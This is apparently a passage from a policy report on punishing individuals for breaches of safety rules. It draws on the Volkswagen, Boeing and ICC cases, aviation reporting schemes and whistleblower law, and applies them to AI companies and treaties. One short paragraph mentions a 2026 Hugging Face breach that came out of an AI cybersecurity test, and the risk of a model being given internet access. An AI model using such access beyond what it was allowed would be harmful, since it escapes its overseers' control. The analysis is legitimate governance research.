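Courts have dealt with cases in other industries where many people contributed to the wrongdoing. The table lists the main criminal cases against engineers and technical managers at Volkswagen and Boeing, and the case of a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos.

| Defendant and rank | Charge | Outcome | Superiors |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Conspiracy | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine (2017) | None convicted in the US |
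| Oliver Schmidt, head of a Volkswagen engineering office in the US | Conspiracy and breaking the Clean Air Act | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine (2017) | None convicted in the US |
| Four former Volkswagen managers in Germany | Fraud | Prison for two, suspended sentences for two (2025, under appeal) | Case against the chief executive suspended because of his health |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX | Fraud | Acquitted (2022) | None charged with a crime |
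| He Jiankui, associate professor and project leader | Illegal medical practice | 3 years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000 (2019) | None convicted |

### Volkswagen

Around 2006, Volkswagen engineers realized they couldn't design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits. They wrote software that recognized when a car was being officially tested and reduced its emissions only then. Volkswagen gave Liang, one of the engineers, the job of making the software recognize the American tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. He pleaded guilty and helped investigators. The judge still fined him ten times what prosecutors had requested, as DW's *Detroit court* (2017) reported.

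Schmidt had much less to do with the software. In his guilty plea, he said he had learned about it in the summer of 2015. That August, he met American regulators twice "on the instructions of management" and hid the software from them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. His sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Liang had worked on the fraud for years. Liang's cooperation explains part of the difference, and Schmidt had also admitted to obstructing justice. Still, the two cases suggest that someone who lies to a regulator for a few weeks can get a longer prison term than someone who spends years building the forbidden product.

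The two men were also the ones American police could reach. Liang lived in California, and officers arrested Schmidt at the end of a holiday in Florida. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. At Schmidt's sentencing, the judge said "senior management has not been held accountable", according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Former VW Manager Sentenced to Seven Years in Emissions Cheating Scandal*.

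German courts convicted people further up the hierarchy, but slowly and with lighter sentences at the top. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The highest-ranking defendant, the Volkswagen brand's former board member for development, got a suspended sentence of one year and three months. A former department head got a suspended sentence of one year and ten months, even though he was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). All four defendants called themselves scapegoats. The presiding judge said that many people had developed the engines within a strict hierarchy, and that prosecutors hadn't charged everyone who played a key part.

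Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, is the most senior person convicted so far. A Munich court found that he hadn't ordered the manipulation but had stopped selling the cars far too late. It gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. Volksstimme's *Diesel-Skandal* reports that an engineer in the same trial received a suspended sentence of the same length and had to pay €50,000, and that Stadler's conviction is now final.

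The trials also show how prosecution can make people hide information. The Braunschweig judge said that witnesses had deliberately given false or vague answers, partly because they had been involved themselves. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reported that more than 30 people face proceedings for false testimony. The last of the Braunschweig trials opened more than 11 years after the fraud came to light, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

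### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS had been operating in both crashes. To avoid immediate prosecution, Boeing signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. The agreement blamed two of Boeing's technical pilots for deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and said that senior management had not facilitated this.

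Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. They alleged that he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the officials who decided how much training pilots needed (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). Four of the six counts went to trial, and the jury acquitted him of all four in less than two hours.

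Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes to the software (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). Prosecutors relied on a message in which Forkner had said that he misled regulators unknowingly. One juror called the events a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying. The 2021 agreement partly supports that view because it records that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the wider role of MCAS. That information didn't reach the officials who wrote the training requirements.

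Nobody else at Boeing faced criminal charges. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle civil claims that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. A judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing in November 2025 after the company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and an appeals court refused to revive the case, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

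### He Jiankui

Deciding whom to punish is much easier when one person runs the project. He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. Thirteen months later, a Shenzhen court convicted him and two collaborators, who all pleaded guilty. His team had forged an ethics certificate, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Chemistry World reported that the authorities also banned all three from reproductive medicine for life. He Jiankui had left prison by April 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory to work on genetic diseases.

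The forged certificate was strong evidence that he knew he was breaking the rules, and made it harder to blame the people it was meant to deceive. A single AI researcher could commit a comparable offense by stealing a model and publishing it. But training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large staff, so most breaches of AI safety commitments would probably be more like the Volkswagen or Boeing case.

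### What happens to reports when people fear punishment

In the fall of 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA responded with a reporting program for near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

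NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. The number of reports in 1998 was half that in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 parliament unanimously made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. The law also punishes anyone who reveals who filed a report.

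| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US: NASA takes over reporting (1976) | No comparable system | About 400 reports a month at first, over 10,000 now |
| Denmark: authority has to disclose reports (1997) | 1996 level | Half that level in 1998 |
| Denmark: new law protects reporters (2001) | About 15 reports a year from air traffic control | More than 900 in the first year |
| Netherlands: three controllers prosecuted (2000) | Level before the prosecution | About half that level |

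Some of the large increase in Danish reports would probably have happened without immunity, because the 2001 law also made it an offense not to report and widened the range of incidents that staff had to report. The drop after 1997 is better evidence that fear discourages reporting, since the main change was that outsiders could read the reports.

The Dutch case is the most direct evidence about prosecution. In 2000, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which one aircraft crossed a runway while another was taking off. Nobody was hurt. The Dutch air traffic control agency then told Flight International that its staff were reporting fewer incidents. But this is one country's experience, and the agency had an interest in protecting its staff from prosecution.

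European data support the same conclusion. FlightGlobal reported that an official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, cited a study that found improvement in every area of air traffic safety except incident reporting. He blamed the lack of legal protection in most European countries. None of these figures shows how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

Even a moderate threat can silence people. Suppose an engineer has made a mistake that carries a $200,000 fine, and investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Staying silent costs $20,000 on average. If the law halves the fine for people who come forward, reporting costs $100,000, so an engineer who cares only about money stays silent. Doubling the fine doubles both figures and doesn't change the choice. The engineer will report the mistake only if the law reduces the fine by more than 90 percent.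 In general, for reporting to be cheaper, the share of the penalty that remains after a report must be smaller than the chance of discovery.

Complete immunity removes the fear of punishment that discourages people from reporting faults, but it also weakens their reason to avoid mistakes. Aviation can accept this more easily than other industries because pilots who make mistakes may die in the crash. AI engineers usually face no comparable danger.

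### Just culture

"Just culture" is aviation's attempt to keep people reporting faults while still punishing some misconduct. Under EU aviation law, employers and regulators shouldn't punish staff for decisions that match their training and experience, but they can still punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. Investigators commonly tell these apart with the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped popularize. They ask whether other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person would achieve little, because a replacement would make the same mistake.

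The technical cases above are fairly easy to sort on this basis if the facts are clear. Liang deliberately made a cheating device work, and Schmidt concealed it. A substitution test might have excused both, since many colleagues had gone along with the fraud. This is why just culture treats deliberate violations separately. Forkner's case was harder because everyone agreed that the regulator had received incomplete information, but the sides disagreed about whether he knew it.

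A nurse's case in Tennessee shows that people can disagree about where the line falls even when they mostly agree on the facts. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, after overriding a safety feature on the medicine cabinet and missing several warnings. The patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once, but the hospital didn't report it to the state as it should have. A jury convicted her in 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and the judge gave her three years' probation. Prosecutors thought she had ignored obvious dangers, but many nurses said that overriding the cabinet was routine and that the verdict would discourage honesty.

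The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between honest and punishable mistakes matters more than where it is drawn. An engineer who doesn't know how a prosecutor will later describe a mistake can't rely on a promise to protect "honest" ones. The American and Danish aviation schemes reduce this uncertainty by basing protection on something the employee can control. In Denmark, employees who report an event within 72 hours get immunity unless it involved an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. An AI law could similarly protect staff who report a faulty test within a few days and punish those who falsify its results.

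### Who decides inside an AI company

The person who knows most about a danger at an AI company often isn't the person who decides what to do about it. The table shows a typical arrangement, though companies differ.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who is likely to understand the risk | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Executives and research leaders | Research leads and safety staff | Budget approvals and computing logs |
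| Setting up a safety test | An engineer or small team | The same people and any outside testers | Configuration files and their edit history |
| Releasing a model | The chief executive or a small senior group | The staff who wrote the risk report | Signed approvals, meeting minutes and the report |

Punishing engineers for the release of an AI system would often punish people who couldn't have stopped it. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the decision. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) also warns that the engineers who design AI systems may have little influence within their organizations.

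Test configuration is different because a fairly junior engineer may control it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, came out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test. An engineer who accidentally gives a model internet access could cause serious harm even if no executive ever considered whether the model should have it. But executives still decide how many people check the configuration and how much time they have.

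Computing logs can show which account started a training run or changed a setting, but usually not who told the account's owner to do it or what that person knew. For that, investigators need messages and meeting notes, which staff can easily stop writing if they expect prosecutors to read them. Companies could instead require a short signed record of each major decision, listing the known test failures, any objections and the person who made the final choice. *What's my role?* makes a related proposal for assigning responsibilities while developers are still building a system.

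### Whistleblower protection in 2026

California's SB 53 contains the strongest AI-specific protection for whistleblowers in the United States. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

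However, this part of the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor isn't covered, and an engineer who trains models but doesn't work on safety may not be either. That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report illegal conduct, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees as well as contractors, and let them seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. It would also bar companies from making staff sign these rights away. That matters because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing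 shares they had already earned. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws protect employees from their employer, whereas the aviation schemes protect people from the state. The difference hardly matters now, because engineers face no personal penalty for breaking an AI safety commitment. If legislators created one, an engineer who reported a skipped test could keep their job but still be fined for helping to skip it. A bill that penalizes engineers would therefore also need to give immunity to those who report their own mistakes.

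### Safety staff and security chiefs

Safety staff would be convenient defendants because they run the tests and write down what they find. If a law requires proof that the defendant knew of a danger, it is easier to use against someone who studied the danger than against a colleague who never asked about it. Corporate security chiefs are in a similar position, and American authorities have already taken legal action against two of them.

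The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is less worrying for honest staff. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Punishing him for the concealment rather than the breach fits the principles of just culture well. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. But prosecutors gave immunity to an Uber lawyer who had worked on the agreements, in return for his testimony.

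The case of Tim Brown, who was in charge of security at SolarWinds, is more troubling. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into American government agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued Brown and SolarWinds for fraud, saying that they had exaggerated the company's security to investors. Its evidence included an internal presentation in which Brown had warned that the company's important assets were "very vulnerable". A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty, but he spent two years as a defendant partly because he had put a warning in writing. An AI safety researcher could learn from this to give such warnings only in conversation.

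It isn't clear how many security chiefs have left because of these cases. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, 70 percent of security leaders said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. Proofpoint found that 72 percent of security chiefs wouldn't join an employer that didn't offer liability insurance. Both companies sell security products, and people who dislike a risk often stay anyway. The Proofpoint result suggests that many would ask for insurance before they left, which would weaken the penalty.

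Medicine provides better data on departures. Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005) compared American states that had limited malpractice lawsuits, for example by capping damages, with states that hadn't. Three years after the reforms, the number of doctors had grown about 3.3 percent more in the states with limits. So personal liability probably drives some professionals away, though not many. The effect could be larger for AI researchers facing prison, because insurance covers malpractice claims but not prison sentences. Researchers may also find it easier to move than doctors, who usually need a new license to practice in another state.

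Even a few departures could do more damage at an AI company if most of them came from the safety team. A researcher who worries about a model has more reason to fear being blamed for it than a colleague who thinks it harmless. If the worried researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less likely to object. Legislators could change this incentive by giving a complete defense to anyone who recorded an objection before the decision, and by holding the person who overruled it responsible for the result. This would give safety staff a reason to write down their concerns and executives a reason to read them.

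## When personal penalties drive states out of agreements

A head of government who wants to avoid a treaty's personal penalties may be able to withdraw the whole country from the treaty, whereas an engineer who resigns to avoid a penalty leaves the law in force for everyone else at the company. Most treaties allow withdrawal after a period of notice, so the people with the most to fear from the penalties may also decide whether their state stays.

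### A condition for staying

A simple illustration shows when such a leader would leave. Suppose that, before counting any penalty, being in the agreement is worth B to the leader and being outside it is worth O. If the chance of punishment is q and its size is s, a leader who stays faces an expected penalty of qs. After the state leaves, a share λ (lambda) of that penalty remains. This share, the penalty's reach after exit, is 0 if leaving removes the penalty completely and 1 if leaving makes no difference.

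A leader who stays can expect B − qs, and one who leaves can expect O − λqs. Staying is at least as good when

B − O ≥ (1 − λ)qs

Suppose membership is worth 5 more than being outside, and the leader faces a 0.5 chance of a penalty of 20, so the expected penalty is 10. If λ is 0, the leader leaves, because escaping the expected penalty of 10 is worth more than the 5 gained from membership. If λ is 0.6, leaving saves the leader only 4, so they stay. The leader is indifferent when λ is 0.5.

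A penalty gives a leader a reason to leave an agreement only to the extent that leaving avoids it. A harsh penalty that still applies in full after exit gives no such reason, while a mild one that exit avoids can drive out a leader who gains little from membership. The harsher the penalty, the more of it must still apply after exit to keep the same leader in. If s doubles to 40, λ must be at least 0.75, and if s is 100, λ must be at least 0.9.

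B and O measure what the leader gains, which may differ from what the country gains. Reach also depends on when the leader breaks the rules. After a country leaves a treaty, the penalties can still apply to breaches committed while it was a member, but usually not to later ones, so a leader who plans more breaches has more to gain by leaving.

### Departures from the International Criminal Court

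The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a good test of this condition, because it punishes only individuals and its members can leave on a year's notice. It tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives presidents and ministers no immunity.

| Country | Whom the court threatened | Notice of exit | Position in early December 2026 |
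|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Senior officials | October 2016 | Outside since October 2017 |
| Philippines | President Rodrigo Duterte | March 2018 | Outside since March 2019, with Duterte on trial |
| Hungary | Israel's prime minister, as a visitor | June 2025 | Still a member after canceling its exit |
| Burkina Faso and Niger | Nobody publicly | June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Mali | Islamist militants, possibly soldiers | June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
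| Venezuela | Officials and soldiers | July 2026 | Due to leave in 2027 |
| Chad and Naoero (formerly Nauru) | Nobody publicly | 2026 | Due to leave in 2027 |
| Tajikistan | Russia's president, as a visitor | November 2026 | Due to leave in November 2027 |

Burundi fits the condition well. The court's prosecutor began examining killings by its security forces in April 2016, and the government gave notice of withdrawal six months later. Judges approved a full investigation two days before the withdrawal took effect, so the court kept its legal power over crimes committed before then. But the court depends on governments to make arrests, and Burundi's government did not want to help. President Pierre Nkurunziza died in 2020 without facing charges.

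Duterte also gave notice of withdrawal soon after the prosecutor began a preliminary examination into killings in his "war on drugs". He left office in 2022, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested him on the court's warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague. His lawyers argued that the court had lost its power over him when the Philippines left. The appeals judges rejected this argument by a majority in April 2026 (Sinaking, 2026, *ICC rejects Duterte’s plea, affirms jurisdiction over drug war case*). Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute preserves the court's power over any matter already "under consideration" when a state leaves, and the judges decided that a preliminary examination counts.

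One judge dissented, arguing that a matter comes under consideration only when judges authorize a formal investigation. On that reading, the court would have had no jurisdiction over Duterte, because the judges didn't authorize an investigation until 2021. According to Gajitos in *Why ICC still has jurisdiction over Duterte despite Philippines’ exit*, the majority thought it would defeat the treaty's purpose if a state could avoid its duties by giving notice of withdrawal once it learned of an examination. Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity (*Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026)).

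The ruling would have had little effect without a change in Philippine politics. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had long refused to cooperate with the court, and his government arrested Duterte only after the alliance between their families had collapsed. When Duterte gave notice in 2018, he could reasonably have expected friendly successors to protect him. A leader's decision depends on how far they expect the court's reach to extend at the time, which can be much less far than the law allows.

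The ruling may also encourage leaders to withdraw their states earlier, before a prosecutor begins an examination. The required year's notice limits this effect, because the prosecutor can still begin one during that year. Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026) noted that the court had no public investigation of Burkina Faso or Niger when they gave notice. If the appeals judges' reading stands, the prosecutor has until June 2027 to start one.

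### Other reasons for leaving

The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger called the court a tool of "neocolonial repression". Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) pointed out that their withdrawal notices didn't mention the growing condemnation of their own forces' atrocities. Fear of prosecution is a plausible motive, but all three governments had also moved closer to Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, faces an ICC warrant. In Mali, the court had so far convicted only Islamist militants, the government's enemies.

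Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced his country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court in April 2025, although he faced no charges himself. He was hosting Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whom Hungary was supposed to arrest. Orbán lost an election a year later. His successor, Péter Magyar, had promised to stay in the court. Days before the exit was due to take effect, parliament voted 133 to 37 to cancel it, according to Newsit's *Η Ουγγαρία παραμένει μέλος του Διεθνούς Ποινικού Δικαστηρίου* (2026). Gambia had also reversed its withdrawal after voters removed the president who ordered it. Both cases resemble the fresh start in McGillivray and Smith's model, although voters had many other reasons to replace these leaders.

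Since July 2026 the United States has been urging countries to quit the International Criminal Court. Chad announced its departure four days after an American official asked it in a phone call to reconsider its membership, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Tajikistan gave notice that it would leave after the court criticized it for not arresting Putin during a visit.

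Venezuela had both motives. The court had been investigating its officials and soldiers since 2021, and in December 2025, while Nicolás Maduro was still president, Venezuela's national assembly voted to repeal the law that ratified the Rome Statute. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026. The government of his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, by then a close ally of Washington, gave the UN formal notice of withdrawal in July (The Straits Times' *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’*).

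### Counting those who stayed

The ICC still has 125 members, including the seven that are leaving, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Burundi and the Philippines have already left, so nine of the 127 states that ever joined, or about 7 percent, have left or given notice that still stands.

Most members never expected the court to investigate their leaders, so the members that had reason to worry make a better comparison. Prosecutors have publicly examined the conduct of the government or its forces in at least eight member states. Burundi and the Philippines left, Venezuela is leaving, and Kenya, Colombia, Nigeria, Guinea and the United Kingdom stayed. Three of the eight have therefore left or are leaving, compared with six of the other 119, or 5 percent. The sample is tiny and leaves out ambiguous cases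 such as Mali and Georgia, but it suggests that investigation makes exit more likely and that most governments under examination stay.

Some governments that stayed in the court found other ways to avoid punishment. The court charged two Kenyan politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over violence after the 2007 election, and in 2013 voters made them president and deputy president. Kenya's parliament voted to leave the court that September, but the government never gave notice of withdrawal. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that the government had withheld evidence. Judges ended Ruto's case in 2016, and one of them cited interference with witnesses. The q in the condition had become so low that neither man had much reason to take Kenya out of the court.

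Guinea reduced the risk by holding its own trial, which the Rome Statute encourages. Its presidential guard had taken part in a massacre at a stadium in 2009. Guinea put its former military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, on trial in 2022, and the ICC prosecutor then closed his own examination. A Guinean court convicted Camara in 2024, but the country's new military ruler pardoned him the next year. Letting a state punish its own officials gives it a reason to stay in an agreement, but an outside body has to check that the punishment is real.

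### Whether the court deters anyone

Keeping states in the court matters only if the threat of prosecution changes what their leaders do. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons tested this in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). In countries with a history of civil war, they compared the number of civilians deliberately killed by governments and rebel groups before and after each country joined the court, and before and after the prosecutor took an interest in it.

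Governments killed fewer civilians after their country joined the court and when the court was active there. The results for rebels were weaker and appeared mainly among groups that wanted recognition from other countries or the public. Jo and Simmons attributed part of the effect to "social deterrence", the fear of losing aid, allies or public support rather than the fear of prison. That seems likely, because the court had completed very few trials in the period they studied.

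However, governments choose whether to join the court, and one that has decided to stop killing civilians may be more willing to do so. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for such differences statistically, but statistical controls can't fully capture a government's intentions. Their data also end before most of the departures. The study is reasonable evidence that the court restrained some governments that remained members, but it doesn't show how those that left would have behaved if they had stayed.

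Penalties with a longer reach can also make a leader harder to remove. Daniel Krcmaric found in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) that since the late 1990s, leaders responsible for atrocities have been much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. Before then, when exile usually protected a leader from arrest, there was no such difference. Duterte's arrest also gives leaders a reason to keep control over who succeeds them.

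### American sanctions on the court's judges

The International Criminal Court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, so Americans, Israelis and Russians face some risk of prosecution even though their countries aren't members. The United States never joined, so it can't leave in protest and has instead tried to weaken the court. It objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrants for Netanyahu and a former Israeli defense minister.

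President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 allowing sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The US began with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and by late 2026 had listed 13 current and former staff members, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). They face asset freezes and travel bans under the same kind of listing that the US uses against weapons scientists.

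Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had canceled his booking for a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device. Neither judge lived in the United States. They lost these services because American companies control much of online payment and travel booking, and because many European banks would rather lose a customer than risk a dispute with the US government.

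The sanctions had also made the court's work harder. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025, the Associated Press reported, though Microsoft said it hadn't cut off the court. The court has since replaced Microsoft software with open-source programs and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance. Infokava reports that a medical project for victims fell more than a year behind because a partner organization withdrew over the sanctions. Member states moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague so sanctioned officials could attend (Libnanews' *CPI* (2026)).

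Nevertheless, the judges kept working. Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, whom the US had sanctioned in June 2025, read out the ruling against Duterte in April 2026. On 9 October 2026, after 20 months of penalties on individuals, the US sanctioned the entire court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US had waited in the hope that the court or its members would change course, but that neither had taken meaningful steps (Yeni Şafak's *US imposes sanctions on ICC, threatens to 'dismantle' court* (2026)).

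Sanctions on the whole court threaten it more seriously, because it needs banks, insurers and software. American licenses allow many of its routine transactions only until 7 April 2027. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes that deadline as an ultimatum to the member states. Some members have reportedly suggested exempting heads of state from prosecution or limiting the court's power over citizens of non-member countries. An amendment would need the support of two-thirds of the members and then ratification. Infokava gives December 2027 as the earliest date for a vote.

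Exempting heads of state would remove their personal reason to leave or attack the court. In the condition, q would fall to zero for them. But then the court could no longer deter sitting leaders, who usually have the most power to order or stop an atrocity.

The American campaign has had limited success with other governments so far. In September 2026 Trump called on every ICC member to withdraw, and Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026) reported on 25 September that only Naoero had done so. Tajikistan followed in November. *The mixed results of the anti-ICC US campaign in Latin America* (Bermúdez Liévano, 2026) found that Chile and Costa Rica had refused, while Ecuador and Colombia showed signs of wanting to please Washington.

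Other countries share the American objection to punishing officials. Human Rights Watch reports that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia adopted a declaration in November expressing concern about state consent and the immunity of state officials. An AI agreement would need the United States and China more than any other countries, because they have most of the leading developers. They would probably never sign a treaty that let an international court imprison their officials.

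### Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran has often threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. The UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 include listings of 43 people, among them nuclear managers and scientists. Those listings don't depend on NPT membership, so leaving the treaty wouldn't unfreeze anyone's bank account. This means λ is about 1 and the personal penalties give Iran's leaders no direct reason to leave.

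They could still provoke retaliation. The sequence of events helps to separate them from the other pressures on Iran.

| Pressure on Iran | Response |
|---|---|
| March 2007: the UN lists 15 more people, freezes a state bank's assets and bans Iranian arms exports | Iran stops giving inspectors early design information about new nuclear sites |
| January 2020: European governments start a process that could restore UN sanctions | The foreign minister threatens to leave the NPT if the case goes to the Security Council |
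| June 2025: Israel and the US bomb nuclear sites | Lawmakers prepare a bill to leave the NPT, and a new law suspends cooperation with inspectors |
| September 2025: UN sanctions return | Lawmakers again call for leaving, but President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran will stay |

Iran's 2007 response came closest to a reaction against personal listings, but the resolution that prompted it also targeted a bank and the arms trade. Iran's 2020 threat concerned the UN sanctions as a whole. Its largest step away from inspections came after the bombing, nearly three months before the UN sanctions returned. The return of the UN list changed little for many of the people on it, because they were already on American or European lists or, in some cases, had died.

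Military attack better explains the renewed threats because it reduced the value of membership. Inspectors had regularly visited the main enrichment sites, but the treaty hadn't protected those sites from bombs. Broad sanctions also hurt far more Iranians than the listings did and gave the government something to bargain over. But leaving could have convinced other countries that Iran was building a bomb and invited another attack. Iran was still in the treaty at the end of 2025, and threatening to leave may well have been more useful to it than leaving.

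### Strict rules or many members

This choice also arises in treaties without personal penalties. In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their agreements and that help with compliance works better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties require so little of states.

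A "deep" treaty makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. A country needs no threat to keep a promise to test AI models it already tests, but a promise to stop training larger models could require it to give up a great deal and would need serious enforcement. States that expect to break such a promise may refuse to join.

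The ICC is an example of this selection. Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013) that the countries that could comply most easily were the most willing to join, while those most likely to have trouble complying generally stayed out. The court's large membership is therefore weak evidence by itself of how much it restrains governments.

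The stay-or-leave condition can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the leaders of ten states all face the same expected penalty. The first leader values membership 1 unit more than being outside, the second 2 units more, and so on up to 10.

| Expected penalty (qs) | Would join | Would stay if λ = 0 | Would stay if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

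Penalties that still apply after a state leaves keep members in, but they don't persuade anyone to join, because a state that never joins faces none of them. They may even discourage states from joining. Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that being able to leave easily can make governments more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. Penalties that outlast membership matter most when one leader joins and a later one wants to leave, as in the Philippines, which joined the ICC in 2011 under Benigno Aquino III, five years before Duterte became president.

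The economist Scott Barrett identified another obstacle in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Countries outside a treaty may enjoy its benefits without paying for them. In a simplified version of his argument, 100 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 4. Three countries that cut together receive 12 each for a cost of 10. If one left, the other two would receive only 8 each and would stop cutting, so all three stay. A fourth member would gain 6 after costs by staying but 12 by leaving, because the other three would still cut. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although every country would gain 390 if all 100 took part.

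If each cut gave every country a benefit of only 0.2, the treaty could hold 50 members, because it would take that many to cover the cost. But full cooperation would then be worth only 10 to each country. In this model, treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating. AI agreements could have the same problem, since other countries' restraint would also make a country outside the agreement safer and give it time to catch up. Punishing the officials of member states would make staying outside even more attractive.

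Barrett's favorite counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It made staying out costly by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also paid poorer countries to comply. Every UN member state eventually joined. In the condition, trade restrictions lower O and payments raise B, so both allow stricter penalties without driving members out. In the first example, if membership were worth 10 instead of 5, the leader would stay even if leaving removed the whole penalty.

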